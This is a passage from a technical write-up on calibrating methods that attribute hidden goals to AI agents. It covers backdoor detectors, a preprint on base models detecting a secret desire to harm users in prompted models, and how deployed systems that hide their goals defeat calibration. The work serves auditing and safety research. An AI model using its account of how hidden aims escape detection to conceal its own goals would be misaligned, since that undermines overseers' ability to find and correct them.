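| 1 step | 39% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 3 steps | 40% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 5 steps | 21% | 99.995% | 99.3% |

On average, the program gives its preferred goal 95%, but it is right about only 88% of the robots.

The average-posterior check misses this overconfidence. For every robot that leads toward A by three steps, there is on average another that leads toward B by three, and the program is equally overconfident about both. The average probability of A is therefore exactly 50%, which matches the prior. A reliability diagram shows the error more clearly than a rank histogram, which has about 14% of the ranks in its outermost tenth instead of 10%.

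The check works a little better when the goals are not equally common. If 80% of the robots have A as their goal and the program is given that figure, its average probability for A is about 77%. But the experimenter would need around 600 robots to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference.

None of these checks would find a problem if the simulated robots had b = 2, as they would in standard simulation-based calibration, because the program's calculation is correct for such robots. Talts and colleagues state that their test covers only the computation, and Modrák and colleagues state that it cannot reveal a mismatch between the assumed model and the process behind real data. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses the simulations to adjust the program's intervals rather than only check them, but the adjustment relies on the same assumptions.

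Testing the assumptions requires agents built without the program's model of behavior. These can be planners written by another team, networks trained with reinforcement learning, or fine-tuned language models. Running the ordinary simulations first is worthwhile, because a program that fails on agents simulated from its own model has a bug or a poor approximation, and its errors on other agents would be hard to interpret.

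An experimenter can also use coded planners to find out which assumption matters, by changing one property at a time and measuring the calibration slope. In the corridor, the slope is the robots' true b divided by the assumed b, so a program that assumes b = 2 has a slope of 0.25 for robots with b = 0.5 and 2 for robots with b = 4. The program is overconfident about the erratic robots and underconfident about the reliable ones, but it ranks the evidence correctly in both cases.

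The program could also treat b as unknown and estimate it from the behavior. If it starts with equal probabilities for b = 1 and b = 2, it assigns A a probability of 98.1% after a robot takes three out of three steps toward A, but 96.2% after the robot takes six out of nine. The lead is three steps in both cases, but the three steps toward B in the second case suggest that the robot is erratic. Estimating b helps only if the true b is among the values the program includes.

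An error in b changes how certain the program is, but other errors can change which goal it favors. Suppose the floor slopes toward A, and robots trying to reach B slip so often that 60% of their steps are toward A. After 50 steps, such a robot will have taken about ten more steps toward A than toward B. If the program's model leaves out the slope, it will count this lead as evidence that A is the goal. With b = 2, it gives B a probability of about two in a billion, and a longer recording makes it more certain of the wrong answer. A shopping assistant whose search tool lists the favored brand first could mislead a program in the same way.

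The prior is also an assumption, and *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) notes that Bayesian probabilities are calibrated in this sense only when the prior matches the process that generated the cases. Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* that errors in the simulator, the noise or the prior can make a posterior biased or overconfident. They correct the posterior using a small number of real or highly accurate cases with known true values. Independently built test agents can provide such cases for goal attribution.

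### When every goal on the list is wrong

On the closed list of shopping goals, promoting the brand got 90% although it was the wrong goal. A longer recording can make such an error worse. If a robot in the corridor has neither goal, it might take each step in a random direction. A program that assumes b = 2 will give one goal a probability above 99.9% once the robot has taken four more steps towards it than towards the other. After 100 steps, 76% of such robots will have a lead of at least four in one direction, and after 10,000 steps, 98% will. More evidence makes the program more certain, but chance determines which goal it chooses.

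*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) analyzes this effect in general. When the models compared are all wrong, and nearly equally so, Bayesian model selection tends to support one with high confidence and reject the others. The paper suggests that this explains the suspiciously high probabilities biologists often obtain for evolutionary trees. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) finds similar overconfidence in prominent macroeconomics and neuroscience applications, where one model received almost all the probability even though other measures of fit showed no large differences.

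In goal attribution, a hypothesis can name the right goal and still be false. The program tests the hypothesis that "the robot wants to reach A and chooses its steps by the exponential rule with b = 2", which is false of a robot that wants to reach A but has b = 1. A simple formula is unlikely to describe a language model's choices exactly, so every hypothesis on the list will probably be false, even if it names the right goal. That does not make every attribution wrong, since the program still ranked the robots with b = 1 correctly. But a probability of 99.9% may reflect a small difference between two hypotheses that both explain the choices poorly.

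Adding random movement to the program's list of alternatives solves the problem for the aimless robots. If one of them takes 55 of its 100 steps toward A, that sequence is about 300 trillion times more probable under random movement than under goal A with b = 2, so the program would reach the right answer. But the experimenter can't always anticipate which alternative is missing.

Talts and colleagues and Modrák and colleagues both recommend posterior predictive checks for problems of this kind. The experimenter simulates new behavior from the program's conclusions and compares it with the recording. A robot that wants to reach A and has b = 2 should take about 88 of 100 steps toward A, give or take three, so a recording with only 55 is incompatible with that conclusion, however high a probability the program assigns it. The same check would usually detect a robot with b = 1, which takes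 about 73 steps toward A. The experimenter doesn't need to know the implanted objective to run the check, but it is less sensitive with short recordings. It could also miss a wrong goal attribution on the sloping floor if the robot slipped often enough to look as if it were heading for A.

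## Correcting overconfident attributions

The corridor program that assumed too much rationality ranked the evidence correctly, but its log-odds were twice as large as they should have been. Halving them would turn its 99.8% into the correct 95.3%. To recalibrate an attributor, the experimenter fits a correction of this kind on test agents whose objectives are known, then applies it to every later probability from the same attributor.

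### Fitting the correction

The slope and intercept from the reliability diagram already define a correction. If logistic regression on the test agents gives an intercept a and a slope b, then

corrected log-odds = a + b × (stated log-odds).

This is Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for classifiers whose scores were not probabilities. Ruth's slope was 0.63 and her intercept 0, so the formula turns her 90% into 80% and her 10% into 20%. If she later says 99%, the formula gives 95%. She never said 99% during the test, so that figure assumes the same slope and intercept apply there.

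Temperature scaling uses a single number T, the temperature, and has no intercept. For a list of goals, the experimenter raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. One attributor in the scoring example gave 90%, 8% and 2% where the true frequencies were 70%, 20% and 10%. With T = 2, the three square roots are 0.95, 0.28 and 0.14, which rescale to 69%, 21% and 10%. The experimenter chooses the T that gives the lowest average log score on the test agents. Temperature scaling never changes which goal comes first. It also can't correct a wrong base rate, because an attributor who guessed one in ten instead of one in two has a slope of 1 and needs an intercept.

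More flexible versions exist for lists of goals. Vector scaling gives each goal its own slope and intercept, and matrix scaling also lets the score for one goal affect the corrected score for another. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared these methods on image and text classifiers. For one network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Vector scaling did about as well, but matrix scaling raised the error to 25.5% because it had to estimate 10,100 numbers from 5,000 labeled pictures and fitted chance patterns in them. With AuditBench's 14 behaviors, matrix scaling would have to estimate 210 numbers from 56 models.

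Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower corrected one. Its correction is the pool-adjacent-violators curve from the reliability diagram. In the example with eight assistants, it turned 10% and 20% into 0%, everything from 30% to 70% into 50%, and 80% and 90% into 100%. The corrected probabilities no longer distinguish an assistant at 30% from one at 70%. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) also warns of this loss of ranking when the labeled set is small. The correction also assigns 0% and 100% on the evidence of only two assistants each, and a single later exception would make the average log score infinite.

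Those certainties cause problems in practice. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested a classifier on 15 datasets for dangerous overconfidence. Its measure flagged 6 datasets before any correction, 3 after Platt scaling and 11 after isotonic regression. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), both methods greatly improved the log score, but the results of isotonic regression varied almost three times as much as those of Platt scaling. With a few dozen test agents, Platt or temperature scaling is safer than isotonic regression.

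### Testing the correction on other agents

A correction nearly always looks good on the agents used to fit it. Platt scaling can't make the log score worse on those agents, because a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would leave the probabilities unchanged. Isotonic regression improves the average log score of the eight assistants from 0.51 to 0.35, but the probabilities of 0 and 1 it produces are not trustworthy.

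Even a calibrated attributor will seem to benefit from a correction if it is scored on the agents used to fit that correction. By a standard approximation, fitting a slope and an intercept on n agents lowers its average log score on those agents by about 1/n and raises it on new agents by about the same amount. With 50 agents, the score appears to improve by 0.02 but gets worse by 0.02 on new agents. Ruth's miscalibration added about 0.04 to her score, so a correction fitted on 50 agents would on average remove about half of that, and one fitted on 25 would remove almost none. Temperature scaling estimates one number instead of two, so it raises the score on new agents by half as much.

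The experimenter has to test the correction on agents that weren't used to fit it. Setting some agents aside is simple but wasteful when there are few, and the alternative is cross-validation. With AuditBench, the experimenter could fit the correction on 13 behaviors, apply it to the models with the fourteenth, and repeat for each behavior. All four versions of a behavior must stay together, since otherwise the experimenter would be testing the correction on near-copies of the agents used to fit it. If the correction doesn't improve the scores on held-out agents, the experimenter should keep the original probabilities.

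Corrections often fail to improve scores on held-out data. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five corrections with 21 kinds of classifier, always on held-out data. Platt scaling improved the log score in only 49.8% of cases, though it improved the score by about 10% on average. Isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. Corrections often harmed the strongest classifiers, partly because they used labeled cases that would otherwise have been training data. An off-the-shelf language model used as an attributor doesn't lose training data this way, because it needs no training on the test agents.

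Two less familiar methods did better. Beta calibration, which improved the log score in 67% of cases, replaces the single slope of Platt scaling with two:

corrected log-odds = c + a ln p − b ln(1 − p).

When a and b are equal, this is ordinary Platt scaling. When they differ, the formula can soften high probabilities more than low ones, which suits an attributor who is overconfident only about goals it considers likely. The Venn–Abers method runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the attribution were true and once as if it were false. For a ninth assistant at 85%, the two runs, using the eight earlier assistants, would give 100% and 50%, which the usual formula combines into 67%. The wide gap between the two figures is a sign that the correction rests on very few cases.

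### A correction from a handful of networks

An early backdoor detector showed that a simple correction can need only a few labeled agents. In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) searched for a small change that made a network misclassify one image, then added the same change to other images. In a backdoored network, such a change tends to work like the hidden trigger and push many images into the same wrong class. The detector's score is the share of attempts that end in the most common wrong class. In one comparison, the score was 0.02 for a clean network and between 0.15 and 0.77 for networks with four different triggers.

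A score of 0.15 doesn't mean a 15% chance of a backdoor, so Huster and Ekwedike used Platt scaling to convert the scores to probabilities. They trained 40 networks, half of them with backdoors, to recognize items of clothing. They then fitted the correction 500 times, each time on a small random set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, so the sizes in this table presumably count the networks of each kind.

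| Size of the labeled set | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.341 |
| 3 | 0.322 |
| 5 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 0.275 |

The ROC-AUC was 0.962 at every size, because Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores. The cross-entropy kept improving as the correction became more accurate, and two clean and two backdoored networks were enough to meet TrojAI's cross-entropy goal of 0.347. An unrestricted logistic fit to one clean and one backdoored network would have an infinite slope, so something, such as a penalty on steep slopes, must have kept it moderate. An experimenter with very few agents should include such a penalty.

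The correction also worked when Huster and Ekwedike fitted it on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with another, with cross-entropy ranging from 0.03 to 0.43 across the twelve combinations. TrojAI's own networks were harder. On those, the detector combined several scores and needed 4 to 32 labeled networks, depending on the round, just to reach a cross-entropy of 0.5. When the researchers fitted it on one round and tested it on another, they reported only the ROC-AUC, so their results don't show whether the probabilities were still calibrated.

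### Reading hidden intentions from a base model

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, a more recent preprint by the independent researcher Oz Amram (October 2026), tries similar corrections on language models with hidden intentions. It uses a base model as the attributor. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be an assistant. According to one theory, that further training selects one of the many characters the base model learned to imitate. If so, the base model should be able to recognize the style of an assistant with a secret aim.

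To compare two candidate intentions, Amram takes these steps:

1. Write a transcript that opens with a short description of the assistant under the first candidate, for example that it secretly wants to harm the user but has no opportunity and so acts helpfully.
2. Add a user's question and the answer that the audited model gave, and calculate the log-probability that the base model assigns to the answer.
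3. Do the same with a description for the second candidate, and subtract the second log-probability from the first.
4. Add up the differences for answers to, say, 30 different questions.

The total is a log-likelihood ratio,

Λ = Σ [ln P(answer | description A, question) − ln P(answer | description B, question)].

A large positive total favors A and a large negative one favors B. The method needs no labeled examples, only the two descriptions.

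The test agents were copies of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open assistant model, and differed only in their system prompts. One prompt gave the model a secret desire to harm the user but told it that the situation offered no opportunity, so it should be helpful, harmless and honest. Another used the same wording with a secret desire to become the user's closest friend. Others made the model love owls, eagles or trains, and one copy had no added prompt. Each copy continued 1,000 number sequences and gave four answers to each of 300 everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change.

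Amram then removed every answer that revealed the prompt. Word filters deleted answers that mentioned animals, trains, harm or secrets, and another copy of Olmo deleted those that seemed harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's. Of 1,200 answers from the model with the secret desire to harm, 1,035 remained. Amram saw no sign of a hidden intention in the answers he inspected.

For comparison, he showed Olmo itself and GPT-4.1 the two candidate system prompts and the same answers, and asked them which assistant had written each answer. The table gives the ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

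| Comparison | Base model, 1 answer | Base model, 30 answers | Better of the two questioned models, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no prompt | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Owls or trains, answers in words | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Owls or trains, number sequences | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles, answers in words | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

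A single answer provides very little evidence, but 30 together separate the prompts well. Given 30 answers and six candidate prompts instead of two, the base model picked the right prompt 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the model without a prompt is a poor control. It lacks any added instructions as well as the secret desire. When Amram replaced the description of secret harm with a vague one about a hidden intention, the base model still separated the secret-harm answers from the unprompted ones. It also perfectly separated the owl lover's answers from the unprompted ones, although the owl lover's prompt involves no secret. The vague description therefore mostly detected the presence of a prompt. The comparison with secret friendship is fairer, since both models had a secret and nearly identical instructions.

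As with any prompted agent, the labels record only which prompt each model received. When harm would have been easy, the model with the secret desire gave harmful answers 5.8% of the time, the same rate as the unprompted model. By the standards of the earlier checks, nobody has shown that it acquired the goal of harming users.

### How much the scores overstate the evidence

Amram tested whether Λ gives the correct log-odds by fitting the slope and intercept on answers whose source he knew. Across eight comparisons, the slopes for single answers ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 and were typically about 0.3, so the base model's scores overstated the evidence by a factor of about three.

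He also scored the answers with the model that had written them, using its real system prompts. This gives the true likelihood ratio, apart from the effect of the filtering, and the slopes were between about 0.9 and 1.4. The overconfidence therefore comes from using a base model and a short description in place of the model and system prompts that produced the answers.

Adding up answers makes the problem much worse. For secret harm against no prompt, the totals over 30 answers had a slope of 0.19 and an intercept of −2.13. Suppose an auditor gets a total of +10 nats. At face value, the probability of secret harm is

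1 / (1 + e^(−10)) = 99.995%.

The corrected log-odds are 0.19 × 10 − 2.13 = −0.23, a probability of about 44%. The correction turns near-certainty of a hostile intention into a slight preference for the innocent explanation. The slope alone would have reduced the probability to 87%, and the intercept lowers it further to 44%. The uncorrected total has to exceed about 11 before the corrected probability favors secret harm, and about 23 before it reaches 90%.

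A simple model shows where these two numbers come from. Suppose the totals for each candidate follow a bell curve, that both curves have variance v, and that their averages are a distance d apart with midpoint m. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds = (d/v)(Λ − m).

The slope is d/v and the intercept is −md/v, so the totals are calibrated only if the variance equals the distance between the averages and the midpoint is zero. Working backward from Amram's figures gives average totals of roughly 25 for secret harm and −2 for no prompt, with a standard deviation of about 12. The variance is about 144, more than five times the distance of 27, so the slope is low. A total of +10 is slightly closer to the no-prompt average, so the corrected probability is below 50%.

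The midpoint is above zero because the description of secret harm fits assistant-written text in general slightly better than the neutral description does. This may be because the secret-harm description also includes the assistant acting helpful, harmless and honest. Amram noticed that the base model gives almost any assistant's answer the highest probability when the description mentions those qualities. The advantage is about a third of a nat per answer, but it adds up over 30 answers. The same kind of bias produced an intercept of +3.48 for owls against trains. Temperature scaling could not have corrected either comparison properly because it has no intercept.

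### Which corrections worked

An auditor who can query a model but doesn't know its intention has no labeled answers from it, so Amram has the auditor create some. The auditor gives the audited model each candidate intention as a system prompt, collects its answers, scores them with the base model, and fits the slope and intercept on these labeled answers. To test this, he fitted the correction on answers to half of the questions and applied it to the other half, over 20 random splits. The table shows the log score for totals over 30 answers, with both candidates weighted equally. The last column comes from fitting the correction on the test half itself, so it shows the best this kind of correction could do.

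| Comparison | Uncorrected | Corrected | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no prompt | 2.115 | 0.349 | 0.298 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | 0.763 | 0.473 | 0.437 |
| Owls or trains, answers in words | 1.631 | 0.309 | 0.234 |
| Owls or no prompt, number sequences | 6.845 | 0.661 | 0.612 |

All four uncorrected scores are worse than 0.693, the score for answering 50% every time, even though the totals ranked the answers better than chance. The correction recovered most of the loss in score from using the raw totals. For owls and number sequences, even the corrected score is barely better than 0.693, because the totals contained little evidence. The corrected totals were mostly a little underconfident, with slopes between 1.0 and 1.8. Amram considers underconfidence the safer error for an auditor.

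Amram fitted a correction on answers from one family of models and applied it to answers from another, scoring both with the same base model. The correction failed. The remaining slopes ranged from 0.1 to 8, where 1 would mean success. With a slope of 0.1, a corrected probability of 99% is right about 61% of the time. With a slope of 8, a corrected probability of 60% is right about 96% of the time. The ranking of answers transferred much better. For example, Qwen2.5's base model separated Olmo's secret-harm answers from its unprompted ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.82. An auditor who checked only the ranking would therefore have missed that the probabilities were badly miscalibrated.

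A correction from another pair of intentions did no better. Amram fitted one on number sequences from the owl and eagle lovers, then applied it to the comparison between secret harm and no prompt. The log score was 0.90, worse than giving no information. The owl and eagle scores needed only a mild correction, with a slope of about 0.5, which would leave a total of +10 at about 99% instead of 44%. Amram concludes that the correction should be fitted on the audited model and the same pair of intentions.

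The study is a single-author preprint that covers only two model families, each at seven billion parameters. The auditor also has to supply the right candidate descriptions. When Amram generated new answers from Olmo with weaker wordings of the owl and train prompts but kept the original descriptions, the ROC-AUC for 30 answers fell to between 0.59 and 0.77.

The greatest limitation is that the test agents got their intentions from system prompts, so an auditor could recreate each agent exactly by using the same prompt. A model that acquired its aim in training may behave differently from one that was told to have it. The comparison with no hidden aim is even harder to make, because the auditor needs sample answers from the audited model without the aim. If training has already given the model a hidden aim of harming users, its unprompted answers also reflect that aim, and the auditor would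 be fitting the correction on samples wrongly labeled innocent.

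## When calibration carries over to a system with an unknown goal

Amram's corrections failed when he moved them from one model family to another, and he could tell because he knew which prompt had produced each answer. The same failure would go unnoticed on a target system, because nobody knows its goal. An experimenter therefore has to work out in advance which differences between the test agents and the target would make the attributor miscalibrated, and which of those differences a calculation can correct for.

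### One more draw from the same population

Suppose the experimenter builds a hundred shopping assistants with randomly drawn goals and then loses the record for one of them. The attributor gives this assistant a 70% chance of promoting the brand. If about 70% of the attributor's other 70% attributions are true, then 70% is the right figure here too, because this assistant got its goal in the same way as the others and the loss of the record had nothing to do with its goal.

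Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that if each agent is recorded as a pair of its evidence and its goal, every ordering of the pairs is equally probable. The assistant without a record could then equally well have been any of the others assigned 70%, so its chance of having the goal is the share of that group that has it. Exchangeability doesn't require independence. If the experimenter shuffles exactly thirty promoters into the hundred agents, each label gives some information about the rest, but all orderings are still equally probable.

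A deployed system differs from an assistant with a lost record, because its developer trained it for other purposes and nobody drew its goal from the experimenter's distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) defines a weaker condition that allows for some differences. Cases v₁, …, v_n are weighted exchangeable if their joint probability density has the form

w₁(v₁) × … × w_n(v_n) × g(v₁, …, v_n),

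where g does not depend on the order of the cases. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. An experimenter who knows the weights can count some test agents more heavily than others, until the target is in effect one more draw from the same population. Whether anyone can know the weights depends on what has changed.

### When only the base rate differs

In the easiest case, agents with the same goal behave alike everywhere, but the goal is more common in the test set than among deployed systems. Machine learning researchers call this label shift or prior shift. The weights then depend only on the goal, and the correction is

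new odds = stated odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

Suppose half of the test agents have a dangerous goal, compared with 2% of deployed systems. If an attributor gives an 80% probability that an agent has a dangerous goal, the odds are 4 to 1. The prior odds are 1 to 1 in the test set and 2 to 98 in deployment, so the odds in deployment become 4 × 2/98, or 0.082, which is a probability of about 7.5%. Counting systems gives the same answer. Of 1,000 deployed systems, 20 are dangerous and 980 are not. If 40% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the others show the evidence, then 8 dangerous systems and 98 harmless ones show it, and 8 out of 106 is about 7.5%.

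For a list of goals, the experimenter multiplies each goal's probability by the ratio of that goal's new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reviews such methods, and *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits the formula to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002). Suppose the three shopping goals were equally common in the test set, but 90% of deployed assistants serve the user, 5% promote the brand and 5% keep conversations short. Stated probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for these goals then become about 98%, 2% and 1%.

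The formula assumes that the stated probabilities were calibrated on the test set. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) calls this a limiting assumption, since modern neural networks don't meet it, and recommends recalibrating them first. Small errors matter most when the stated probability is near 100%. If an attributor assigns 99% to a group of attributions and 90% of them are true, the error on the test set is 9 percentage points. At a base rate of 2%, the formula turns the 99% into 67%, but the correct figure is 16%.

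### When nobody knows the base rate

No survey has established what share of AI systems have dangerous goals. In principle, an experimenter can estimate this base rate from how often a detector flags deployed systems, without knowing which ones are dangerous. Suppose the detector flags 80% of dangerous agents and 5% of harmless ones. If a share π of deployed systems is dangerous, the detector will flag a share of 0.05 + 0.75π. But with 200 systems, a base rate of 2% would produce about 13 flags and a base rate of zero about 10. Chance alone shifts these counts by about 3, so the two rates are hard to tell apart. The estimate also assumes that the detector works as well on deployed systems as on test agents.

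In *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, Brümmer and Swart (2014) explain that when a forensic expert reports a likelihood ratio, the court supplies the prior odds. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that speaker verification systems also commonly output likelihood ratios, because their developers usually don't know the base rate in advance. A goal attributor can also report a likelihood ratio, along with the probability it implies at each of several base rates. The 80% from the half-and-half test set corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. A ratio of 100 is shown for comparison.

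| Base rate of the goal | Probability with a ratio of 4 | Probability with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 20% | 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 31% | 92% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 9% |

*Bayesian accuracy estimates for diagnostic tests to detect tuberculosis*, a study of captive bears in Cambodia and Vietnam, took this approach because nobody knew how common tuberculosis was at the study sites. It combined each test's likelihood ratio with five assumed starting probabilities from 2.5% to 75%.

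Often the decision-maker needs only a rough idea of the base rate. Suppose the shop will remove any assistant that has at least a 10% chance of leaking data. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability reaches 10% when the base rate is 2.7%, so the shop only has to judge whether leaking is more or less common than 2.7%. Brümmer and Swart treat the court's decision the same way, combining the prior odds with the harm of a wrong verdict into a single threshold for the likelihood ratio.

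A likelihood ratio can also be wrong, and the error may show only at some base rates. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) therefore scores each method at every prior, using an archive of cases with known answers. The glass-comparison system in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* scored very well at even odds, but it did no better than ignoring the evidence once the logarithm of the prior odds fell to −3 (about one in a thousand in base 10). Its largest likelihood ratios were miscalibrated, and only very large ratios matter for a goal that rare.

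Small test sets make such errors more likely. Brümmer and Swart calculated likelihood ratios from bell curves fitted to a speaker recognizer's scores. With only 9 same-speaker and 27 different-speaker scores, the usual method gave overconfident ratios because it treated the fitted curves as exact. Averaging over all the curves consistent with the scores gave more moderate ratios and fewer wrong decisions. The two methods differed less with 30 same-speaker and 405 different-speaker scores. An experimenter with a few dozen test agents has a reason to use the averaging method, especially if the goal is rare.

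### When the mix of agents or situations differs

The base-rate correction treats all agents with a goal as alike, but some pursue it more openly than others. Doctors call the resulting problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical family doctor who reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopedic clinic, and the test correctly classified about 97% of each group. The second covered the general population, where the test detected 72% of infections and correctly ruled out infection in 92% of people without one. One in ten of the doctor's patients with symptoms is infected. For these patients, a positive result implies a 78% chance of infection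 based on the first report, but only 50% based on the second.

Both figures use the correct base rate. They differ because the hospital sample contained few borderline cases, which are the ones tests get wrong. A set of test agents can have the same fault. If the experimenter's brand promoters push the brand in every conversation and the clean controls never mention it, the likelihood ratios will be too extreme for a deployed population of mild promoters and assistants that happen to favor the brand. Usher-Smith and colleagues conclude that adjusting for the base rate only partly corrects for such differences, and they recommend testing in the population where doctors will use the test, which nobody can do for unknown goals.

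Some differences in the mix are repairable. Take again the attributor who said 70% for equal numbers of kitchenware and electronics assistants, of which 95% and 45% served the user. Suppose nine out of ten deployed assistants sell electronics. The experimenter weights each test agent by

w(x) = share of x among deployed systems / share of x among test agents,

where x is the kind of agent. Electronics assistants get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and kitchenware assistants get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted share that serves the user is 50%, so the attributor's 70% is too high for this population. The price is a less precise estimate, since a hundred unequally weighted agents provide about as much information as 61 equally weighted ones.

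Reweighting requires overlap: every kind of agent or situation found in deployment must also occur in the test set. If some deployed assistants sell medicines and no test assistant does, the test set has no examples to weight more heavily. A single test assistant that sells medicines would hardly be better. If it made up 1% of the test set and such assistants made up 30% of deployment, its weight would be 30, and one label would determine 30% of the result. The experimenter must also be able to observe x in the deployed systems. It is easy to observe which products an assistant sells, but nobody can count how many deployed promoters are mild ones without first knowing which assistants are promoters.

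An attributor who is already calibrated within each kind of agent doesn't need reweighting. One who says 95% for kitchenware assistants and 45% for electronics assistants stays calibrated however the proportions change. The general version of this property is multicalibration. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, define it by the condition

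E[(Y − f)h | f] = 0 for every h in a chosen collection,

where f is the stated probability, Y is 1 if the attribution is true and 0 otherwise, and each h is a way of weighting the agents. They cite a proof by Kim and colleagues that a multicalibrated predictor remains calibrated in a new population if the collection includes the weights w(x) that lead to it. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a related guarantee, also for weights that fit the chosen collection. The experimenter doesn't need to know the deployed mix in advance, but does have to anticipate in which respects it may differ.

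### When the same goal shows itself differently

So far, a given kind of evidence from a given kind of agent has meant the same thing in deployment as in the test set, apart from the effect of different base rates. This may not be true for a goal that arose in ordinary training. An assistant that learned to promote the brand from thousands of documents may repeat phrases from them, while one that came to promote it because sales earned rewards would have no such phrases to repeat. The training method matters even among implanted objectives. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results, which concern a model's internal workings, depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the model organism.

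A target may also have a reason to hide its goal. In the test set, 60% of promoters and 20% of other assistants mention the brand unprompted. Suppose deployed promoters have learned to avoid this and do it only 5% of the time, while the other assistants still do it 20% of the time. If half of the assistants are promoters, one that mentions the brand now has a 20% chance of being a promoter, and one that doesn't has a 54% chance. An unprompted mention is now evidence against being a promoter, but the attributor still assigns probabilities of 75% and 33%, so its ranking is wrong as well as its probabilities.

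Neither of the earlier corrections helps. Changing the base rate alters the number of promoters, but 60% of them still mention the brand. Giving more weight to the assistants that don't mention it leaves the share of promoters among them at 33%. To match the deployed assistants, the experimenter would have to divide the weight of promoters that mention the brand by 12 and multiply the weight of promoters that don't by more than two. Calculating those weights requires knowing how often deployed promoters mention the brand, which nobody can find out without knowing which deployed assistants are promoters.

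Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to weights that depend on both the evidence and the answer. This protects against specific changes the experimenter has thought of, but each added change leaves fewer predictors that meet the condition. Protection against every possible change is unattainable, because the weights would have to include one equal to the answer itself, and only a predictor that always knows the answer would then qualify.

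Smith and colleagues describe the same gap for deception detectors. They accept that a detector developed on simple, trained responses might also work on strategic deception, but point out that a developer would want evidence of this before acting on the detector's output in a costly way, such as by pausing a deployment.

### When nobody implanted the goal

The target may have a goal that no test agent had. The target and the test agents then lack overlap in goals, rather than in situations, and the base-rate formula can't be used because it divides by the goal's old base rate, which is zero. An attributor can put some probability on "none of these", but the test checks that probability only for the unlisted goals that the experimenter chose to implant.

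Researchers have no agreed list of drives for language models as they do for animals, and the training process may not provide one. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model's goal is to reduce the training loss, the error that training minimizes, to saying that every animal's goal is to maximize its genetic fitness. Evolution selects for fitness, yet animals don't think about it. Training may similarly produce goals that are hard to guess from what it rewarded, and experimenters can only implant goals that somebody has thought of.

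### Two populations that no test can tell apart

Studying the target systems more closely may not show which of these differences apply, because the same observations can fit different explanations, even in a simple case. In the half-and-half test set, 40% of assistants mention the brand unprompted, and 75% of those that do are promoters. Suppose only 24% of deployed assistants mention it.

One explanation is that promoters are rarer in deployment. The base rate would then have to be 10%, since 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, and an assistant that mentions the brand would have a 25% chance of being a promoter. Another is that fewer developers use the kind of training material that leads to such mentions, in which case an assistant that mentions the brand would still have a 75% chance of being a promoter. Both explanations fit every test result and everything observed about the deployed assistants.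 *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan et al., 2022) gives an example with the same structure, in which any method that is right about one of these kinds of change must be wrong about the other.

Suppose the experimenter knows exactly how goals and evidence are related in the test set, and exactly how often each body of evidence e occurs among target systems, P(e). For any function q(e) with values between 0 and 1, there is a possible target population in which systems that show e have the goal with probability q(e). In that population, the share of systems that show e and have the goal is P(e)q(e), and the share that show e and don't have it is P(e)(1 − q(e)). These add up to P(e), so the observations are the same for every q. The test results are also the same, since they concern other agents. The experimenter's data therefore fit a population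 in which every system has the goal (q = 1) as well as one in which none does (q = 0).

Collecting more evidence of the same kind doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that P(e) is known exactly. Garg and colleagues prove that, for classifiers in general, accuracy on a target population can be determined only if assumptions about the change narrow q down to a single function, so no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change. Even a correct assumption may not be enough for a program that has to learn from labeled test cases and unlabeled target cases. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem showing that such a program's error can exceed one half with high probability, even when the evidence means the same thing in both populations and the populations look similar by a standard measure.

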